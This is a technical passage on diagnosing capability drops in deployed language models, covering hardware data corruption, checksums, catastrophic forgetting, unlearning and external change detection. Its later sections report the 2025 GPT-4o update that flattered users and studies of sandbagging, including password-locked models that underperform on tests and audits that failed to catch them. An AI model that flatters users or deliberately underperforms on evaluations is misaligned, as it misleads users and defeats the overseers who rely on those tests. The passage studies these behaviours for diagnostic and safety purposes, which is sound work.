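None of these symptoms is specific to hardware. One of the tested models sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault, but a misconfiguration on Anthropic's TPU servers also put Thai text into English answers.

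### How often hardware errs

Facebook began to investigate silent data corruption in its data centres in 2018 and described it in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). It found that some of the errors came from particular processors and recurred when those processors repeated the same work. Engineers had mostly thought of such errors as random events caused by radiation. Google engineers published a similar account, *Cores that don't count*, also in 2021. Both papers concerned ordinary processors rather than the chips that run large models.

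The best public figures on how often AI chips silently corrupt data come from training, where one bad chip can disturb a calculation spread over thousands of chips. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) cites two of these figures. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs and attributed six interruptions over 54 days to silent data corruption. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

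Meta's figure equals one interruption per 400 years of GPU time. At that rate, a service with 1,000 GPUs would have one about every five months, and a single server with eight GPUs would have one every 50 years. The true error rate must be higher, since this figure counts only errors that someone noticed and traced. But training keeps chips under heavy load for months, which can expose defects that lighter work would not.

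A cloud provider also lent Ma and colleagues 15 faulty machines that had failed its tests. The researchers paired each with a healthy machine doing identical work. Healthy machines produced identical results down to the last bit, so any difference within a pair came from the fault. The worst machine got 2.9% of the values wrong in one part of the calculation. Others got fewer than one value in a billion wrong, or none at all in that test. Errors came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct work.

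The researchers then used these machines to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks. Most of the resulting models were as accurate as those from the healthy machine. But one scored 0% on a reading test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%, because a burst of errors near the end of training had ruined its weights. The number of errors a machine made was a poor guide to the harm. The machine that produced the failed model was among those with few errors, and it produced normal models for other tasks. The machine with the most errors produced a normal model for the same reading test.

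With simulated faults, researchers can run many more trials. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, worked out from the design of Nvidia's H100 chip how permanent defects would distort its results, then introduced those distortions into 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Depending on the number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with a model that predicted text as well as usual. Defects that showed up in 1% of training steps or fewer made no measurable difference. In the smaller model, the other runs failed in different ways:

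| Format | Run crashed | Run finished with changed quality |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| bf16 | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| 8-bit floating point | 41.9% | 0.5% |

A crash wastes time, but engineers notice it. They may not notice when a run finishes with a worse model, so in this respect float16 was the riskiest format, although Huang and colleagues rated it safer than bf16 for a model in use. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the crashes to a narrower range of representable numbers, but that can't explain the bf16 crashes, because bf16's range is far wider than float16's. Those crashes more likely happen because the worst bf16 errors are so large that the next steps overflow.

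Some models whose training looked normal still lost accuracy on later tests of reading and reasoning. Such a model could reach users as a new release that is weaker than it should be. Checking its file would not reveal the problem, because the file matches what training produced.

### Error-correcting memory and deliberate corruption

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each group of data bits. The usual kind corrects one wrong bit in a group and detects two, but it can miss three or more. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of protection for running models, treats memory faults as solved by this method and covers only calculation errors. That assumption is a little optimistic because some GPUs and some of the small memories inside chips lack full protection. Error-correcting memory also doesn't detect or correct a processor's multiplication errors.

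Error correction has also been the main defence against people who corrupt memory on purpose. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that an attacker could flip bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card and reduce a model's accuracy by up to 80%. Nvidia advised customers to switch on error correction. According to *GPUThor* (2026), this stopped that attack and three later ones, but *GPUThor* also presents an attack on GPUs with error correction switched on. Operators who share hardware with strangers therefore can't treat error correction as a complete defence.

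### Checksums

A checksum is a short number calculated from a larger set of data. A server can catch an incomplete or altered checkpoint file by computing the file's checksum at loading and comparing it with the developer's value. This check proves only that the file is the right one. It would have missed the SGLang bug in which the second stage never loaded the output layer, because the file itself was complete.

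The server can also periodically recalculate a checksum of the weights in memory. Weights shouldn't change while a model is in use, so a changed checksum means they are damaged. For most models, this check reads about as much memory as generating one token, so running it hourly adds little load.

Another kind of checksum tests the arithmetic. Suppose a chip has to multiply two small tables of numbers:

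$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of the first table add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by the second table gives (62, 72), which matches the column totals of the answer, as it should. If the chip had written 51 instead of 50, the second total would be 73 instead of 72, revealing the error. But if the 8 were a weight that had changed to 9 in memory, both calculations would use the 9 and still match. Operators therefore need to check the weights separately.

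Huang and colleagues applied such checks to the most vulnerable third of the multiplications and estimate that this prevents 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from faults. Ma and colleagues found that checksums missed too many errors and raised too many false alarms to be reliable on their faulty machines. Ma's result deserves more weight because the faults came from real defects, whereas Huang's were simulated bit flips. Checksums can also miss small errors because they have to tolerate the small mismatches that rounding causes even on healthy chips.

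Repeating a calculation avoids that problem if the two results should be identical. Huang and colleagues had the model generate the first token of each answer twice, which caught 82% of the harmful calculation errors and delayed that token by about 3%. This also misses altered weights, since both attempts use them. For training, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes repeating the latest step when an update looks suspicious. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recomputes only the part of the attention mechanism where faults had the most lasting effect, and its full set of protections slows training by 2% to 7%. Both groups tested only models with fewer than two billion parameters.

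### Known-answer tests and the removal of machines

In a known-answer test, a machine does work whose correct result the operator already has. The cloud provider that lent its machines to Ma and colleagues tests each one on installation and again whenever a customer returns it. One test is a short training run whose outputs must all match stored values. If a machine fails, the provider takes it out of service for repair. *SiliFuzz* (2021) describes a related way to test ordinary processors by generating large numbers of small test programs and comparing their results across many machines.

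These tests can run only on an idle machine, and a long job can keep a machine busy for months. Some of the 15 faulty machines had passed their first tests and failed only after a period of use. The tests also have to put a realistic load on the chip. One faulty machine made very few errors when the researchers slowed it down by comparing its intermediate results in detail, but it made errors at every step when they interrupted it less.

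For a model in service, operators can send the same prompts to every machine and compare the log probabilities. Batch size alone changes the last digits, so operators should keep it constant or use batch-invariant kernels. They should also compare only machines with the same chips and software. If one machine's results still differ from the others', operators should take it out of service before diagnosing it, since the other machines can usually handle its traffic.

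### How likely damage is in a fleet-wide drop

Independent hardware faults rarely affect many machines at once. In the invented case, the pass rate fell from 85% to 81%. If each task ran on one machine, and damaged machines failed every task, damaged machines must have handled about 5% of the tasks. A provider with 100 machines would need five of them to fail overnight, which is very unlikely at the failure rates seen in training. With 20 machines, one failure would be enough, but all the extra failed tasks would come from that machine, and many of its answers would probably be gibberish.

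Coding agents are more exposed to a faulty machine because each task takes many requests. If one machine in 100 is faulty and the router picks a machine at random for each request, 26% of tasks with 30 requests will reach the faulty machine at least once. A single machine could therefore cause what looks to a customer like a general drop in capability.

Damage to the whole fleet needs a shared cause. The most plausible is a corrupt checkpoint that the provider copied to every machine. The drop would then begin with a deployment, and every machine would make the same errors. A cooling failure could cause weak chips in one building to start making errors. A design error could affect every chip of one type, but it would normally have been there from the start, so it would cause a sudden drop only after a change in workload or software version.

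Public accounts of past incidents also suggest that hardware is an unlikely cause. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI blamed a failing chip or a corrupt file in its accounts of its incidents from 2024 to 2026. These accounts are a biased sample, because a provider that finds one bad machine can remove it without telling anyone. Even so, when capability drops suddenly and moderately across many machines, an investigator should first check what the provider deployed that day. Comparing checksums and results machine by machine is quick enough to do at the same time.

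## Retraining, and whether a lost ability is erased, suppressed or withheld

If the provider deployed a newly trained model that day, the checksums will match and the machines will give consistent results, but the model may still be worse at some tasks. Training that adds one ability can damage another, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers also remove some abilities on purpose. In either case, the ability may be gone from the weights, or it may remain there but no longer show in the model's answers.

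### How learning one task harms another

A model with only two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

In the old task, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, which the model gives with weights of 1 and 1. The developer now trains the model on a new task, where the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. The model outputs 1. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the error. The second weight stays at 1 because its input was 0, so it had no effect on the output. The first weight rises to 3. The model now solves the new task, but its output on the old one is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

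The damage happened because both tasks use the first weight and the training data contained no old example, so the gradient came only from the error on the new task. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training would find them if the developer mixed in the old example.

Developers call this mixing "replay". The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recipe that combines new material with the base model's original training data and with answers the base model wrote. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that text the model wrote itself was enough to nearly eliminate forgetting, so a developer can use replay without having kept the old data. Replay stopped working when the model had little spare capacity. The toy model would have the same problem if it had only the first weight, since no single number can give both 2 and 3.

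*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes most forgetting to tokens in the training text that differ from what the model confidently predicts. Longer initial training can also make a model forget more when a developer later fine-tunes it, according to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026).

### How much models forget

Developers mostly retrain models in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

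Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL and dozens more with SFT, on maths, science questions or tool use. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new skill while the benchmark scores hardly changed. The SFT models reached similar scores on the new task but lost old abilities, most sharply when the new task was maths. RL and SFT differed in the same way when a robot model was trained to pick up a can and tested on opening and closing drawers.

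Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured the effect in somewhat larger models. Their figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a slight improvement:

| Model and new task | Gain with SFT | Loss elsewhere with SFT | Gain with RL | Loss elsewhere with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
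| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |

Both groups think RL does less harm because the model learns from its own current answers. Suppose a model has to name an even digit. Before training, it answers "4" 40% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd digit the other 50%. RL rewards both even digits, so it mostly amplifies what the model already does, and might end at 78% "4", 20% "8" and 2% odd. If the examples for SFT all happen to use "8", the model might end at 97% "8", 1% "4" and 2% odd. Both versions are right 98% of the time, but the second has moved further from the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance:

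$$D = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after training. The divergence is about 1.3 for the RL version and 2.9 for the SFT version.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. When they trained the small network by SFT on answers chosen to keep the distance as short as possible, it forgot even less than with RL. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, explaining only 34% to 58% of the variation in the small network. An investigator who compares two checkpoint files number by number will therefore learn that the model changed, but little about how much ability it lost.

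The KL rule is probably not a general law. Chen and colleagues found that it didn't always hold in their experiments, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that KL distance doesn't fully predict forgetting. That study also found that RL preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that much of the damage blamed on SFT comes from training settings chosen only to maximize the new skill. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, matters most. In one comparison, a gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on a tool-use test, about one correct answer out of 97, but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. When they repeated the experiment that had shown a 38.5-point loss, they found an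 SFT setting that matched RL on the new task with essentially no loss of other abilities.

SFT did less well on some tasks. On questions from the American bar exam, its best compromise gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while a method that trains the model on its own answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The second method also worked over a wider range of settings, so it is safer for a developer who tunes carelessly. So the disagreement is partly about whether researchers should compare methods at their best settings or at the settings developers are likely to choose.

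Losses seem to be smaller in models that developers have released. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with the versions they came from, on 12 benchmarks. Most forgetting was low to moderate. The largest losses were in knowledge and culture, while maths and logic often improved. The study found no clear difference between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL).

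They counted the flips from right to wrong and subtracted those that lucky guesses would cause. With $k$ options per question and accuracies of $a$ before and $b$ after, the correction is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b)$$

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answer becomes right, 10% of the items have flipped from right to wrong. The correction for guessing is 0.067 × 0.30, or 2%, which leaves 8%. The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula. The correction doesn't account for ordinary variation between runs, and since the models answered at a temperature of 0.6, some of the remaining flips are probably noise.

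Retraining the model could easily cause the drop from 85% to 81% in the invented case, even if the provider's published averages had gone up. Two findings by Joshi and colleagues suggest how a provider might miss it. The loss on the new task and the size of the weight changes were much the same in runs with and without severe forgetting, so the problem couldn't be spotted in the training logs. Most of the damage was in tests where the model had to write an answer, such as code or maths, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. But the provider wouldn't need to run every old test, because three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, maths and safety, led to the same choice of settings as all nine.

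### GPT-4o in April 2025

A retrained model can also pass its tests and still be worse for users. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

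The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for illustration, that an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.95. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.75. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.74. RL would then make flattery more common, even though neither signal has changed.

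OpenAI's tests before release covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results "generally looked good". A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a particularly poor check of sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

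On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, a rollback that took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the faulty version's system prompt, compared it with the one in use after the rollback, and found differences that could explain the flattery. Because OpenAI had edited the prompt before the rollback, those differences may have been part of the repair, which an outside investigator could mistake for the cause.

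The fault was in behaviour more than capability. OpenAI reported no loss of skill in maths or coding, and Willison (2025) called the problem a "personality bug". A set of 500 automatically graded coding tasks would probably not have revealed it. Sycophancy can still make work worse, for example when a model agrees with a programmer's wrong diagnosis. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a release over behavioural problems even when the other measurements look good.

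### Abilities that developers remove on purpose

Developers sometimes train a model to lose something, such as private data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. This is called unlearning, and its goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the material. Retraining from scratch without the material would achieve this but costs too much, so developers adjust the finished model instead. Many methods minimize a combined loss:

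$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the unwanted material, and the second rises if the model gets worse on everything else. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The two terms conflict wherever the unwanted and wanted material depend on the same weights, so legitimate skills close to the removed one are the most likely to be damaged.

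Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, made a 6-billion-parameter model unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and program code. At its gentlest setting, the simplest method lowered accuracy on the unwanted material from 78.9% to 65.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep, from 65.5% to 54.0%. Training on random answers did less damage. At the strongest setting, it lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on the retained material, but by only 4.6 points on the unwanted material. The paper describes the damage to retained material as modest, at 2% to 5%, but it reports losses of 11.5 to 16 points for the simplest method.

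The damage can accumulate when removal requests arrive one after another. In some of the longer sequences Xu and colleagues tested, performance collapsed on both the material to be removed and the material to be kept. A developer that processes deletions every month could therefore release several versions with no visible harm before releasing one that is clearly worse.

Training a model to refuse certain requests can have a similar side effect. Suppose a developer trains a coding model not to help with cyberattacks. A request to repair a security hole contains much of the same vocabulary and code as a request to exploit one, so the model may start to refuse both. An operator can recognize an open refusal by reading the model's answers to the failed tasks, but a vague or incomplete answer is harder to classify because it looks like a loss of skill. Operators who work near a restricted subject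 should include some legitimate tasks from it in their test set and record refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Erased, suppressed and withheld abilities

A low score after retraining is compatible with three different states of the model:

| State | What the weights contain | Effect of a better prompt | Effect of brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Too little to rebuild the ability | None | The model has to learn the ability again |
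| Suppressed | Most of the ability, but ordinary requests no longer bring it out | Sometimes restores it | Usually restores it quickly |
| Withheld | The whole ability, which the model uses only under certain conditions | May restore it if it changes those conditions | Has restored it in tests with artificial examples |

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) gives a clear example of suppression. A model that knew a set of facts almost perfectly began to learn a second set, and within 150 training steps its accuracy on the first had fallen to about 10%. The researchers then briefly trained the damaged model on half of the old facts and tested it on the other half. If the old facts had been erased, the model should have scored close to zero on the half it hadn't just seen. It didn't, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

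*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can stop answering with facts it still contains. Suppose that, when asked about a French monument, a model gives "Paris" a logit of 5, "Oslo" 2 and "Boston" 3. It then learns many new facts whose answers are all American cities. Early in training, the quickest way to reduce the error is to favour American cities in general, and because the old and new questions are similar, this change affects the old ones too. If it adds 4 to "Boston", that logit rises to 7 and the model answers "Boston". But "Paris" still has a higher logit than "Oslo", so the model still distinguishes between the old answers. If the researchers subtract the shared change of 4, the model answers "Paris" again.

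They did the equivalent in a small model trained on invented biographies, and the collapse disappeared. A slow decline remained, caused by changes specific to each fact. In the example, such a change would push "Paris" below "Oslo", and subtracting the shared shift can't reverse it.

In the same model, the collapse also partly reversed without any intervention. Favouring one group of answers helps only until the model has to choose within that group. As the model learned the individual new facts, training undid the shared shift towards that group and the old facts came back, although the data contained no old examples. A developer who tested an early checkpoint from such a run would have measured a severe loss that more training would have reduced.

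Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model. When the new facts were arbitrary, the model's recall of the old ones collapsed and then recovered, as before. When the new facts had a pattern, such as car models made by car companies, recall of the old facts did not recover during training, because the shared shift was still useful for the new ones. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence of suppression, but only for simple facts in one small pretrained model, and nobody has shown that the loss of a programming skill works the same way.

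### What recovery shows, and what failure to recover doesn't

If an ability returns after brief retraining, most of what the model needs for it was probably still in the weights. But the retraining might instead have taught the ability from scratch. With arbitrary facts, an investigator can rule this out by training the model on some of them and testing it on the others, as in the experiment with the two halves. This works less well for skills, because training on ten solved date-parsing problems will help any model solve another, whether or not it had the skill before.

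A comparison model can help show whether retraining restored an ability or taught it anew. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. After fine-tuning on harmless material, the unlearned model tends to recover the removed content, whereas the model that never saw it ideally should not. An investigator who suspects suppression can give the same brief training to the affected model and to a similar model that never had the ability. If both improve equally, the training probably taught them the skill. If only the affected model improves quickly, it probably still had the skill.

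Recovering an ability with a better prompt is stronger evidence that it wasn't erased than recovering it by retraining, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged. This holds only if the new prompt doesn't contain the answer or explain the method.

A failed attempt to restore a lost ability is weak evidence that the ability was erased, because another method may still work. Xu and colleagues found that after unlearning had caused a general collapse, new prompts and worked examples did not restore performance, but brief retraining did. In the OLMo experiment with patterned facts, further training on the new data didn't restore the old facts, but an edit to the same weights did. An attempt can also fail because of a bad learning rate, too few examples or unsuitable data. Investigators should therefore report that the ability didn't return under the methods they tried, and list those methods.

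A customer with access only to an endpoint can usually just try different prompts, which can sometimes show that an ability survives but can't show that it is gone. The developer can do more, but it can repair the service without settling the question, since restoring the old checkpoint brings the ability back in all three cases. The distinction matters when the developer wants to keep the new model. A suppressed ability may need only a little replay or a changed prompt, but the developer would have to retrain an erased one.

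### Could the model be underperforming deliberately?

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. Researchers study it mainly because regulators and developers rely on tests of dangerous abilities, and if a model underperforms on them, developers might deploy it with too few safeguards. Sandbagging could also explain an ordinary drop in capability, but operators would need evidence beyond the drop itself.

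The published evidence that models withhold abilities comes from artificial settings. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which models could follow instructions to do badly on selected tests, and some underperformed strategically without being directly told to. Such experiments usually give the model a reason to score low. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes one in which the prompt states that the model has already answered 10 questions correctly and that any model with more than 10 correct answers will be trained to remove its capabilities. These studies show what models can do when a test supplies a motive, but they don't estimate how often deployed models withhold abilities.

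Psychologists have a test for people who fake memory problems, and researchers have tried it on models. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get 25 right, give or take about 4. A score of 10 is so unlikely by chance that the person must know many of the answers and be avoiding them.

The test for below-chance scores failed on small models. When told to underperform, they mostly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that a small Llama model chose option E or F for 58% of its answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly across positions, such a model will score close to chance, as would a model that lacks the ability. A score well below chance is good evidence that a model is avoiding correct answers, but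 a score at chance doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial of detection methods, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Each of these two had to score at least 10 points higher on one of the tests when given the password, which proved that it had the ability. The other three models were harmless, but the team could give them odd habits as decoys. A second team had to identify the two sandbaggers.

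In the first phase, the second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers and missing one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had up to 80 more hours and could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

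Training was much better at restoring performance than at identifying the sandbaggers. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

These results may not apply to a model that developed such behaviour by itself. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a trained-in password may be easier to restore than models that underperform to reach a goal. Models that reason openly about their strategy could also be easier to detect. The study had only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of investigators, so its success rates are rough estimates.

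Sandbagging is a poor first guess for a sudden drop in capability, mainly because it doesn't explain the timing. If the weights, the prompt and the software are the same on Tuesday as on Monday, the model has the same tendency to underperform on both days. Something else must have changed to trigger the sandbagging, and looking for that change already involves checking for retraining and reconfiguration.

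A model also has no obvious motive to withhold an ability when asked to fix a date parser, since nothing in such a routine request suggests that a good answer will have bad consequences for the model. Withholding is very hard to confirm, because even specialists with full access to the weights did no better than chance, and a customer can see much less.

The possibility that a model is withholding an ability deserves more attention when its losses depend on what the test appears to be for. For example, a new model may do much worse than its predecessor on tests of dangerous abilities but just as well on harmless tasks of the same difficulty. Even then, refusal training is a more likely explanation, since developers deliberately train models to refuse dangerous work. In another case, the model's score may drop when the prompt mentions what will happen to models that do well, which ordinary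 forgetting wouldn't readily cause. Taylor and colleagues also point out that shallow unlearning, or training that removes only open refusals, could leave a model with hidden underperformance that nobody intended.

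## Detecting a change from outside the provider

A customer who suspects a silent update can send the same prompts again and compare the new answers with the old ones. Even an unchanged system's answers to the same prompt vary, so the customer has to collect many answers from each period and test whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

### Comparing two samples of text

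*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of this kind that needs only the text of the answers. If the older sample comes from the same endpoint, the test checks for a change over time. If it comes from a trusted copy of an open-weight model, the test checks whether a host serves the model it advertises.

The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then compares the similarity within each sample with the similarity between them:

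$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) statistic adds the average similarity of two answers from the old sample to the average similarity of two answers from the new one, then subtracts twice the average similarity of an old answer and a new one. Suppose similarity is the number of positions where two answers have the same word. If the old answers are "the bank opened" and "the bank closed", and the new ones are "the firm opened" and "the firm closed", two answers from the same sample match in two positions, while an old and a new answer match in 1.5 on average. The statistic is therefore 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. For samples from the same distribution, it would be close to 0.

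The customer can use a permutation test to check whether the statistic is larger than chance would produce. The customer pools all the answers, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a value as large as the original, the two samples probably come from different distributions.

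In simulations, Gao and colleagues gave a model 25 prompts that asked it to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected ten answers to each. The test detected quantized and watermarked copies with a median probability of 77.4%. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) It also detected a model fine-tuned on a single pass through 1,000 examples more than half the time. It did so even when the examples were program code, which suggests that training on one subject slightly changes a model's answers on others.

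In a summer 2024 test of 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed more than a different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* estimates that hourly checks would cost about $146 a year per endpoint.

### Tracking log probabilities

Log probabilities contain more information than text. If a token's probability falls from 67% to 65%, a customer can notice after a few answers by checking the log probability, but needs thousands of answers if they see only the chosen tokens.

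The tracking method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. With that token, the provider returns the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method averages each token's log probability over several requests and compares the averages from two periods:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

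Here $n$ is the number of different tokens in the two samples, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ before and after. If a token is missing from one response, the method gives it the lowest log probability in that response, since its true log probability can't be higher.

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 in the first period and −0.43, −1.38 and −2.33 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.08, so their mean, $S$, is about 0.043. A permutation test then randomly reassigns the responses to the two periods and recalculates $S$ each time. If only 4 of 1,000 random groupings give an $S$ at least that large, the endpoint has very probably changed.

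To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered copies of each of five open-weight models by fine-tuning the model, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise. The smallest changes were a single fine-tuning step and the deletion of about 0.1% of the weights.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
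| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that the statistic is higher when the original is compared with an altered copy than when it is compared with itself. Guessing would score 0.5. The uncertainty ranges of the first two methods overlap, so the large difference in cost is better established than the difference in accuracy. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at the paper's assumed prices for GPT-4.1. Each benchmark test used ten responses from each version, so a customer who sends one request an hour would need several hours to collect enough new responses to match it.

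All the methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on instead of the full set of weights. After one training step, LoRA had changed a small model's weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had.

In the field study of 189 endpoints, the researchers compared each day's responses with the next day's. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This strict rule reduced false alarms, but it would have missed most of the tiny changes that the method detected in the laboratory.

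The 37 suspected changes came from seven of the ten providers. Two were counted twice because they appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there were at most 35 separate events. Endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 changes in 11.3 years of combined observation. The other hosts, which serve open-weight models, had 34 in 31.5 years, about four times the rate.

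The researchers found no change on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but Ristea and Mavroudis later saw OpenAI return dozens of configuration codes under one dated model name. Although the two studies covered different months and models, their results suggest that many changes in the configuration code have little or no effect on the output.

Nobody has confirmed any of the 37 changes. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

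The method's main practical weakness is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, which gives access to the models of many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them.

### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

The same four researchers and two colleagues later found a way to detect small changes from the output tokens alone (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). Their method uses "border inputs", which are prompts where the top two tokens are almost equally likely to come next.

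If only two tokens matter and the first leads the second by $d$ in its logit, the softmax gives the first token the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. With an exact tie, $p$ is 50% at any temperature. Now suppose a small change to the weights gives the first token a lead of 0.02. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only to 50.5%, and a customer would need tens of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%, which a few dozen answers would reveal.

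Low temperature helps detect a change only if the top tokens are nearly tied. If the top token's logit leads by 1, that token appears practically every time at a temperature of 0.01, and raising its lead to 1.02 makes no visible difference. Chauvin and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become easier to detect on prompts where the top tokens are tied and harder to detect on others.

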